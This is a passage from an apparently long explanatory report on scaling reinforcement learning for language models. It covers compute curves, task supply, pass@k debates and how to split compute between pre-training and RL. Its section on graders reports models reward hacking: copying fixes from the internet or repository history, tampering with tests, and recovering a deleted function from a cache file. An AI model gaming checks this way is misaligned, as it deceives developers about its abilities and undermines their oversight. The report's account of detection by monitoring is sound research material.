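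More precise arithmetic brought one of the biggest improvements in the first round. Developers use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to train on them, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. These errors affect the ratio that limits each update. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Switching to a different loss function, CISPO, also raised it by a large margin. With the original function, the model stops learning from a token once its ratio passes the limit, while CISPO caps only the token's weight, so the model keeps learning from every token.

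Larger batches and longer rollouts also raised the performance ceiling, although both slowed progress at first. A bigger model helped even more. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

Other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens and rollouts and whether to divide advantages by a standard deviation, mainly affected speed. Generating new rollouts while training on earlier ones barely changed the ceiling, but it let the model approach that ceiling with much less compute.

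The distinction between ceiling and speed is not clear-cut. When the team reversed the choices in ScaleRL one by one, most of the resulting recipes, including those with the old loss function or the old arithmetic, reached about the same ceiling and differed mostly in speed. So a change that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may only speed up a strong one. The ceilings of three identical runs also varied by about two percentage points either way, so small differences in ceiling mean little.

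The curve is useful because early scores can mislead. A recipe with longer rollouts scores worse than its rival at first but overtakes it later, so a developer who compared scores after a short run would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. For Scout, they fitted it to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. They therefore confirmed the forecasts only over a two- to threefold increase in compute, whereas developers routinely plan large pre-training runs from far smaller ones. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier.

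### The straight line, and where it ends

Several studies in 2026 used a simpler law:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and every tenfold increase in compute adds b to it. As *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, this is a first-order approximation to the S-shaped curve. On a logarithmic compute axis, that curve is symmetrical around Cmid, where it switches from bending upward to bending downward, so its middle is almost straight. At Cmid, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀), which is 23 percentage points in the example above.

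| RL compute, as a multiple of Cmid | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 86.1% |

Between half and twice Cmid, the curve and the straight line are too close to tell apart in a real training run. At ten times Cmid, the line is already above the curve's ceiling, and at about 400 times Cmid it passes 100%.

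Researchers still use the straight line because a short run can't show where the ceiling is. A curve with a ceiling of 80% and a gentler slope (B = 0.68) stays within one percentage point of the first curve, whose ceiling is 60%, from half of Cmid to twice Cmid. Someone with data from only that range couldn't tell which ceiling was right. Using a straight line avoids having to guess the ceiling, but it doesn't predict that the curve will later flatten.

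In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and some coding. They fitted the laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute for mathematics and for average scores, but much less reliable for coding and planning tests.

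The team also showed mathematically why two formulas can both fit so well. In a simplified model, RL works by making the language model more likely to choose a valid reasoning strategy. Over a limited range, both formulas closely approximate how that probability changes. This supports using them for short-range forecasts, but a good fit is weak evidence for either formula beyond that range.

The shape of the returns also depends on the measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained small neural networks from scratch to play two video games. Raw game scores were hard to predict, so the team had the trained players compete on identical levels and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the ratings by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend held well enough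 to predict runs up to a hundred times larger. On the usual Elo scale, a player trained with ten times the compute of another would beat it about 80% of the time. Elo has no maximum, so ratings can keep rising at this rate, whereas a pass rate must level off. With R₀ at 0 and A at 100%, the S-shaped curve gives odds of success equal to (C/Cmid)ᴮ, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by a constant, just as a fixed Elo gain multiplies the odds of winning.

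But Zheng and colleagues found that in one of the games, the best network size did not grow steadily with compute. They argue that no scaling law will hold for arbitrary RL environments. This is a reason to be careful about applying a language model's scaling curve from competition mathematics to, say, office work.

### Microsoft's long climb

MAI-Thinking-1 is a much larger test, with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. Microsoft AI started RL from a model that had not been trained on any written chains of thought, so the model had to learn to reason during RL. The company trained three specialist models: one for science and mathematics, one for software work, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them by fine-tuning a single model on their rollouts.

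Microsoft AI describes the improvement as log-linear over many thousands of training steps. Its charts show the science specialist's scores on the 2025 AIME and on hard programming problems, and the software specialist's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs. The finished model scored 97.0% on the AIME and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

The science curve, however, combines more than one training run. Small numerical errors sometimes built up until training collapsed, and returning to an earlier copy of the model often didn't help because the damage had begun many steps before it became visible. Microsoft AI instead fine-tuned a fresh model on about a million rollouts from the failed run and resumed RL from there. It used the same procedure to switch to better base models as they became available. Meanwhile, it raised the maximum rollout length from 8,000 tokens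 to 128,000.

So the rising line combines the effects of more RL, better base models and longer reasoning. The horizontal axis also shows training steps, and the later steps took more compute than the early ones because their rollouts were longer. The charts are good evidence that a developer can keep RL productive for a very long time, but they don't show how much ten times the compute would help with everything else fixed.

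They are also compatible with the S-shaped curve. A better base model or a higher limit on rollout length can raise the curve's ceiling, and a series of S-shaped curves with rising ceilings can look like a single straight line. Scores on the AIME, though, can rise only three more percentage points, so measuring further progress will require harder tests.

### How much compute developers put into RL

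Developers have disclosed little about how much compute they use for RL, and the figures they have published measure different things. DeepSeek's are among the clearest. It used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train its experimental model R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for pre-training.

OpenAI has disclosed that its RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3. xAI has disclosed a tenfold increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4, according to Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The RL share, the fraction of a model's total training compute used for RL, can't be calculated from these increases alone. For example, if RL for Grok 3 used 2% as much compute as its pre-training, a tenfold increase would bring RL to 20% of Grok 3's pre-training compute, but if it used 10%, the same increase would bring RL to 100%.

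The highest disclosed proportions come from Cursor, which starts from base models it didn't pre-train. For Composer 1.5, Cursor used 20 times as much RL as for the previous version, on the same base model, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The marketing agency Digital Applied adds that post-training took more compute than pre-training the base model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* and the newsletter post *Model Drop* both cite a Cursor chart on Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, which shows about 85% of the total compute going to Cursor's own training. If the other 15% is what the Chinese company Moonshot used to train the base model, Kimi K2.5, Cursor used nearly six times as much. Cursor's part seems to include further pre-training on code, so the RL share would be somewhat below 85%.

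Microsoft AI's largest RL job ran on 4,864 chips, compared with about 8,000 chips of an earlier type for pre-training. The company has not disclosed total compute, and outsiders can't work out the ratio of RL to pre-training compute without knowing how long each job lasted.

Only outside estimates exist for the leading companies. SemiAnalysis's figure of 55% for post-training and RL in late 2026 covers the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it isn't the RL share of any particular model. Two of the firm's analysts, Kourabi and Patel (2026), argued in January that growth in RL compute was producing major gains in capability. Their claim fits the record up to then, since OpenAI's pre-training loss had barely moved for years, but most of the recent fall in loss came after they wrote.

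Based on these figures, RL's share of training compute appears to have grown from a few per cent in early 2025 to more than half for some models in 2026. The upper figure comes from a specialised coding company and an outside estimate, so it is less well supported than the trend.

### The supply of tasks

More RL compute is useful only if there are suitable tasks to train on. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the result. Many tasks also need an environment where the model can act, such as a copy of a software project or an imitation of a travel website. For an article published by Epoch AI in 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments.

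A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000, and a convincing replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. These sums are small compared with spending on compute. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so a bad $200 task can waste twelve times its price in compute. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. According to the interviewees, the main difficulty is maintaining quality as the number of tasks grows, because supervising experts is harder than finding them.

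When Microsoft AI searched public software projects for coding tasks, only about one in 400 proposed changes passed its checks. It started with 102 million changes, of which about 4.87 million were linked to a description of the problem and met its other basic conditions. An AI agent built a working copy of the project for 2.08 million of these, and 745,452 of those had tests that failed before the original programmer's fix and passed after it. Of these, 265,617 survived a last round of checks, in which doing nothing had to fail, the real fix had to pass, and repeated tests had to give the same result. Microsoft AI still had to rewrite many of the problem descriptions because they were too vague.

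Tasks also become less useful as the model improves, because in more and more groups every rollout succeeds, which teaches the model nothing. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Cursor's Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training tasks. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company responded by creating harder tasks during training, and it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of synthetic task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to write it again. The program's existing tests serve as the grader.

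Synthetic tasks ease the shortage, at least in programming. They are harder to make for work where no test can show whether the result is good. Even in programming, some solutions that pass the tests may be much better designed than others.

### Graders that the model can exploit

GRPO reinforces whatever earns a reward. If one of the two successful rollouts in the earlier example had copied the answer from a forgotten file, it would have received the same advantage of +1.73 as one that solved the problem, and the model would have become more likely to look for such files. Researchers call this reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

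Microsoft AI found that the model cheated on its coding tasks in three main ways: it looked up the original fix on the internet, searched the project's stored history for it, or tampered with the tests. The company restricted internet access, deleted all history dated after the problem, and restored the test files before grading. But the model could still interfere with the software that runs the tests, so Microsoft AI also had language models monitor the rollouts.

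More capable models find less obvious loopholes. Composer 2.5 was supposed to rebuild a deleted function, but it found a leftover cache file, worked out the file's format and recovered part of the function's definition. In another task it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor discovered both cases with automated monitoring. Each loophole that developers miss inflates the measured returns to RL, because the training score rises without an improvement in the ability it is supposed to measure.

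Graders can also reject correct answers. If the stored answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, training penalizes correct rollouts. Microsoft AI therefore looked for problems where its strongest model's answers rarely matched the stored one. A judge then compared the model's most common answer with the stored answer, without being told which was which. If the judge preferred the model's answer, the company dropped the problem.

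### Long rollouts and idle chips

Long tasks make the learning signal less precise. A rollout on a software task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message and goes on to succeed, training reinforces the mistaken call along with everything else. To address this, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to move towards the changed probabilities at that point without the hint.

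Long rollouts also make it hard to use the hardware well. Some attempts finish quickly while others install software or make a long series of tool calls, so a simple schedule leaves chips idle, according to the AI Engineer conference site's summary of a talk about Cursor's training. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated rollouts and the other 768 trained the model on them.

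The usual solution is to let the model keep writing new rollouts while the learning continues. But the model changes before a long rollout is finished, and learning from outdated rollouts can make training unstable. Microsoft AI discarded any rollout that was more than 40 learning steps old. The slowest rollouts become the most outdated, and they usually come from the hardest problems. Cursor loads new parameters onto the chips in the middle of a rollout, so that the later tokens come from a more recent version of the model.

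Extra chips can't completely remove this constraint. Suppose half of all rollouts take longer than 93 minutes, as in the Microsoft AI software run that Lambert describes, and the 40-step limit applies. To keep even half of its rollouts, the developer can take no more than 40 learning steps every 93 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 steps take at least 16 days. More chips would allow more rollouts per step but wouldn't raise the maximum rate of steps.

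## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

GRPO can only reinforce what a model does in its own rollouts, so RL might only make a model reliable at things it could already do sometimes. If so, pre-training limits what RL can achieve, and more RL compute adds little once the model gets close to that limit. If RL can also create abilities that the base model lacked, more RL compute can keep improving results without a better base model.

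### Giving the base model many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt in mathematics, programming and problems with images, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

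The team also ran RL itself, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems.

| Stage | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

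On new problems, the last 300 steps added only three points to pass@1 and took more than four off pass@256.

On the 2024 AIME, another model of the same size solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before RL. After RL it solved 19, all of which it had also solved before. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The team read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved on a test of school mathematics, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. In programming, a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems it could solve.

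Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a test has two problems, one that can be solved with algebra and one that requires a systematic search through cases. Algebra earns a reward on most training problems, so after RL the model tries it on almost every problem.

| | Success per attempt, algebra problem | Success per attempt, search problem | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
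| Before RL | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.1% | 45.1% | 50.5% | 54.8% |

Including the search problem in the training set might not prevent this, because if the model succeeds 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain no success to learn from. The trained model is still far better for a user who wants one answer.

Pass@k is an informative test of what a model "can" do only for a realistic number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve anything. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a clear case of sharpening. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before RL, when it always chose the most probable token, and right afterwards. When the original model sampled its answers instead,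 it solved 24% of the problems on one attempt and all 29 within 64.

### Problems the base model could not solve

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL gives a model little incentive to learn a new skill if the base model already solves the training problems in a few attempts. To avoid this, they designed a task with 25 functions, each of which has a meaningless name and changes a string of letters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "book" into "bok", and another repeats the whole string, turning "bok" into "bokbok".

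The team first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B until it knew what each function did. It then used RL on problems that applied two functions in a row, and tested the model on combinations of functions held out from those problems. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. RL on single functions barely improved accuracy on these longer combinations. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems never got it above 2.6% on combinations of three.

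On problems that combined five functions, the RL-trained model led the original by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts. On problems with only one or two functions, its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. The same training therefore made the model more reliable on easy problems and also increased the range of hard problems it could solve.

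Later studies support the finding but differ on what the model must know beforehand. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, pre-trained a model on simple symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew exactly what it had seen. After RL, it solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, a model that could solve single arithmetic problems benefited from RL on chains of three to five only if its fine-tuning data had included chains of two.

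*Composition-RL* (2026) tried the idea on ordinary mathematics by joining pairs of problems so that solving one required the answer to the other. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after this training and 40% after ordinary RL. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created a small programming language that no model had seen before. They based it on a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model had a pass@128 of zero, so ordinary GRPO could teach it nothing.

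The team therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed, and complete solutions began to appear, though very rarely. The team then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then shot up to nearly 100%. The original model may have had a tiny chance of success, since a solution that turns up once in 10,000 attempts would usually be missing from 128, but nobody could have used that model to solve these puzzles.

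The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a complete solution. In another experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, but almost none where the motion required a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics, where RL improved the skills it trained but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

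Longer training can also help. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), prolonged RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved results by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. RL procedures often penalise a model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and this run periodically replaced the reference with a newer copy so that the model could keep changing. These gains alone don't show whether the model gained new abilities or made better use of old ones. But according to Sun and colleagues, an earlier prolonged run called ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles where it had started out weak.

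### What RL changes in a chess model

A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so researchers can measure how RL changes the probability of each one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* trained language models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on chess alone. Pre-training used 54 billion tokens of human games, with each move written as four tokens. During fine-tuning, the models learned to write out several possible continuations as a chain of thought before choosing a move. RL then used puzzles with a single correct line of play, and a model earned a reward only if it found every move.

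The team ran RL on four of the sizes. Pass@1 rose throughout, but except in the smallest of the four, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. Extra pre-training often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. (The experiment also produced a formula that predicts results after RL from pre-training.)

To find out why, Shen and colleagues followed a 50-million-parameter model through 750 steps of RL. They sampled 128 chains of thought per puzzle to estimate how likely the model was to play each legal move, and identified three main kinds of change.

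| Change | What happens to the moves | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying a correct move | The correct move is already among the model's top three and becomes more probable | Dominates on easy puzzles |
| Finding a buried move | The correct move starts with a probability below 5% and enters the top three | More common on hard puzzles |
| Reinforcing a wrong move | The correct move stays outside the top three, while the model's wrong favourite becomes more probable | More common on hard puzzles |

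In one of the hardest puzzles, the pre-trained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. RL then gradually made the right move the most likely, though a different wrong move kept a substantial share.

Uniform sharpening can't produce such a reversal. It raises every move's probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With a power of 2, for example, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would change to 78%, 20% and 2%, keeping the same order. For the chess model, sharpening by the best-fitting power, 1.35, accounted for only 17% of the difference between its move probabilities before and after RL.

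RL reinforces wrong moves even though they earn no reward, probably because the model uses the same parameters for every puzzle. About 70% of the RL puzzles came from the two easiest of five difficulty levels, so habits that work on easy puzzles can carry over to hard ones. If every attempt at a hard puzzle fails, GRPO can't correct those habits.

Pass@16 hardly changed because the losses on some puzzles offset the gains on others. But "finding" a move means less here than in Sun and colleagues' experiment. A move with a probability of 4% has about an even chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so the model could already produce some of these moves. The proportions also come from one tiny model with a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and Shen and colleagues warn against applying them to ordinary language models.

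### Gains and losses in other subjects

RL in one subject can improve or damage a model's performance in others. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a slightly smaller Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help in every other area.

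Yuan and colleagues found that the gains from RL on their string functions transferred to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, only if the model had already learned basic Countdown problems. That model's accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from 17% to 35%, while a model without that preparation failed completely.

The effect on coverage, the range of problems a model can solve within many attempts, also varied. Cheng and colleagues most often found that RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on a task called BoxNet, which the Qwen model rarely solved at first, mathematics training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contest problems, whether Qwen's coverage rose or fell depended on whether the training included coding or only mathematics.

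The team also compared the methods Qwen used on 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the later ones used binary search, which is much faster. Some of these methods were probably rare rather than new, because a method the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

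In Cheng and colleagues' simplified model of RL, coverage can widen or narrow even though training creates no new strategies. It widens when training makes a rare but useful strategy common, and it narrows when training drives out a strategy that some problems require. So even a large increase in pass@1024 doesn't prove that RL created a new strategy.

### Longer runs and larger models

These experiments refute the strict claim that RL can never take a model beyond its base model's practical reach, but they don't show how often RL does this in the largest models. Yue and colleagues ran RL for 450 steps and Cheng and colleagues for 200, compared with many thousands for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. Outsiders can't repeat the pass@k comparison on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because the companies don't release their base models.

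Short runs can miss late gains. If Sun and colleagues had stopped 200 steps after changing the reward, they would have reported a failure. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy seemed to level off at 30.0%, but another 2,000 steps raised it to 40.8%. Longer training could also lower pass@256 further, since it was still falling when Yue and colleagues' run ended.

The distinction between sharpening and adding abilities partly breaks down for long tasks. If a software task requires 20 steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If RL on shorter tasks raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete the long task 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no practical number of attempts would have made its work reliable. This matters more for the long software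 tasks that developers now use in RL than for the mathematics problems in most of these experiments.

Developers can also change the starting point between rounds of RL. Microsoft AI restarted RL from a fresh model fine-tuned on earlier rollouts, which lets each round begin with a model that already does routinely what the previous model had to learn.

Pre-training still matters a great deal because RL needs existing abilities to build on. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that changing the probabilities of existing solutions can't explain all of RL's gains. But it also cites work in which RL mainly helped models carry out methods they already knew, while weak planning blocked progress on less familiar problems. A developer can check for such obstacles by giving the base model a few hundred attempts at the target tasks. If it sometimes succeeds, RL will probably make it more reliable.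 If it never does, more of the same RL probably won't help unless the developer can give partial credit, find suitable easier tasks or start from a better base model.

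## Dividing training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning

When total training compute is fixed, using more for RL leaves less for pre-training. If pre-training stops too early, RL starts from a model that rarely succeeds, so there is little to reinforce. If pre-training goes on too long, too little compute remains for RL to make the model succeed reliably. Khatri and colleagues took the base model as given when they measured the returns to RL, so their curves can't show the best way to divide compute between the two stages.

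### A joint law for both stages

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured the trade-off with its chess models. The team combined four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, with different amounts of pre-training. Every model then had the same fine-tuning and 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. One formula describes all 36 runs:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

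R is pass@1 after RL on puzzles of medium difficulty, and C_RL is the RL compute. The equation is the straight-line law for RL, except that both constants depend on the base model. f(L) is the pass rate that a model with pre-training loss L reaches after a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, which the team set at 10²⁰ FLOP. g(N, D) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens.

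Pre-training loss predicted performance after RL very well. The rank correlation was 0.93 after 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 after 10²⁰, where 1 would mean that ordering the models by loss gives exactly their order after RL. Equal reductions in loss brought unequal gains. With the fitted constants, lowering the loss from 0.60 to 0.55 raises the predicted pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL from 9% to 14%, and lowering it to 0.50 raises it to 24%.

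Longer pre-training also made RL more productive. Pre-training on ten times as many tokens added about 1.7 percentage points to g, roughly twice as much as using ten times as many parameters. That is a large effect, since g is only about four points for a model with a loss of 0.50, judging by the team's fits at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP. For the 20-million-parameter models, RL ran long enough for the team to estimate where the S-shaped curve would level off. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pre-training loss.

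To find the best split, the team fitted a Chinchilla-style formula to the chess models' loss and used it to predict the result of about 400 ways of dividing each of 260 budgets. The predicted best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model did. The share also rose with budget in the actual runs, from 5% to 32% in the best runs of the 20-million-parameter model. Many splits did almost as well as the best one, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

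These shares maximise pass@1. Extra pre-training often raised pass@16 more than RL did, so a developer whose users can run sixteen attempts and check them automatically should put a smaller share of compute into RL.

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text. They saved 14 copies after between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pre-training, fine-tuned each on about 860,000 worked solutions, and then ran up to 3,000 steps of RL. Copies with lower loss again did better after RL, and the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute again grew with the number of pre-training tokens. These results support both parts of the law. But Shen and colleagues tested only one model size and didn't calculate the best share of compute for RL, so the percentages still come only from the chess experiments.

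Evidence from larger models is less controlled. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used scores from about 7,000 models to estimate, for each amount of pre-training compute, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. This score rose with pre-training compute along an S-shaped curve, reaching 54% on a hard mathematics test at 10²⁴ FLOP. Base models came close to it on tests of knowledge but fell well short in mathematics and in following instructions. The mathematics curve also rose over time, so developers were getting more out of the same pre-training compute. The best share of compute for RL is therefore probably higher for a mathematics model than for one that mainly needs to know facts. The data don't show how much higher, because they don't include post-training compute.

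### The best split in a simple case

A simplified calculation shows where such percentages come from. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds a points to a score, that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds g points, and that neither affects the other. If RL gets a share s of the total compute C, then

score = constant + a × log₁₀((1 − s)C) + g × log₁₀(sC)

Moving a little compute from pre-training to RL raises the score as long as g/s is larger than a/(1 − s). At the best split the two are equal, which gives

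s = g / (a + g)

If a is 12 and g is 4, the best RL share is 25%. This share doesn't depend on C, so it is the same for small and large laboratories.

| RL share | Score compared with the best split |
|---|---|
| 1% | −4.1 points |
| 10% | −0.6 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.9 |
| 90% | −8.3 |

Any share from 10% to 50% comes within a point of the best result, and only extreme shares do much worse, which is why so many splits did nearly equally well in the chess study.

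The same formula works if the budget is in dollars or chip-hours, but RL's share of the budget can then differ from its share of FLOP. Suppose a FLOP of RL costs ten times as much as a FLOP of pre-training because chips stand idle during long rollouts. The developer should still spend 25% of the money on RL, but that buys only about 3% of the total FLOP. A low RL share of FLOP can therefore result from a sensible split of spending.

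Now suppose that pre-training also raises g, as it did in chess, by 2 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A better base model makes all the RL that follows more productive, so each tenfold increase in RL compute also raises a, the return to pre-training, by 2 points. If the total budget grows tenfold, a and g rise from 12 and 4 to about 14 and 6, and the best RL share rises from 25% to about 30%. The best share is about 33% at a hundred times the original budget and about 35% at a thousand times.

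The RL share is rising towards one half, because adding the same amount to two unequal numbers brings their ratio closer to one. If RL had the higher return at the start, its share would fall towards one half instead, so this interaction alone can't explain an RL share above 50%. A share that high requires g to be larger than a, for instance because the returns to pre-training have shrunk. In chess those returns must eventually shrink, since the fitted loss can't fall below about 0.41 however much compute goes into pre-training. But RL has ceilings too, and as a model approaches one of them, g shrinks and the best RL share falls.

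### A model in which the RL share later falls

In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) studied a system simple enough to analyse mathematically. In pre-training, the system estimates which directions in high-dimensional data carry useful information. More data makes this estimate more precise, and it stays fixed afterwards. A simple classifier then learns to make six yes-or-no decisions in a row. In supervised fine-tuning, it receives a correction for every decision, but some of the corrections (20% in the main calculation) are wrong. In RL, it receives a reward only when all six decisions are right.

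A classifier that guesses gets all six decisions right 1.6% of the time, so RL alone starts very slowly. Once fine-tuning has raised its accuracy to 80% per decision, it earns a reward in 26% of attempts. Experiments with a 1-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics showed a similar effect. RL alone made almost no progress at first, while models that began with some fine-tuning improved quickly.

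When the team optimised all three stages together, pre-training received the most compute at every budget. As the budget grew, RL's share rose and then fell, whereas in the chess study it only rose.

Much of the difference comes from fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues gave every model the same fine-tuning, so additional compute could go only to pre-training or RL. In the analytical model, fine-tuning draws on the same budget, and more of it raises the accuracy that RL reaches. For a given amount of pre-training, the best split between fine-tuning and RL therefore shifts towards fine-tuning as compute grows. The best plan favours fine-tuning when the corrections are perfect, but the more errors they contain, the more compute should go to RL.

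The two studies also assume different returns to RL. The chess law has no ceiling for RL, because most of the runs ended well before their curves levelled off. In the analytical model, RL approaches a limit set largely by the fixed results of pre-training. Near that limit, ten times as much pre-training data cuts the remaining error to about a third, and no amount of extra RL can do the same. This probably contributes to the later fall in RL's share of compute.

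Both results can therefore be right if the chess runs cover only the range where the share is still rising. Patel and colleagues show that the share needn't rise forever, but developers can't use their model to predict when it will start falling, because the model has a single layer, its six decisions are independent of one another, and an attempt takes as much compute in fine-tuning as in RL. A real developer can also raise RL's ceiling with new tasks, longer rollouts or a better base model, as Microsoft AI did, and that would delay the fall.

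### Dividing the RL budget itself

Once a developer has set aside compute for RL, it has to choose how large a model to train, how many rollouts to generate, how often to update the model and how much compute to use for grading.

A larger model needs more compute per token but usually learns more from each one. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran RL on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with about 50,000 mathematics problems. Larger models generally improved faster for the same compute, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. When compute was small, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because it could train for more steps. For a fixed amount of training, using each problem 25 times did no noticeable harm, but using each 100 times caused overfitting.

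Zheng and colleagues found a similar balance in the video games they studied. With ten times the compute, it was best to make the network about 2.7 times as large and train it on about 3.7 times as much game experience. This is fairly close to Chinchilla's finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

For a given model, the number of rollouts is the product of three choices:

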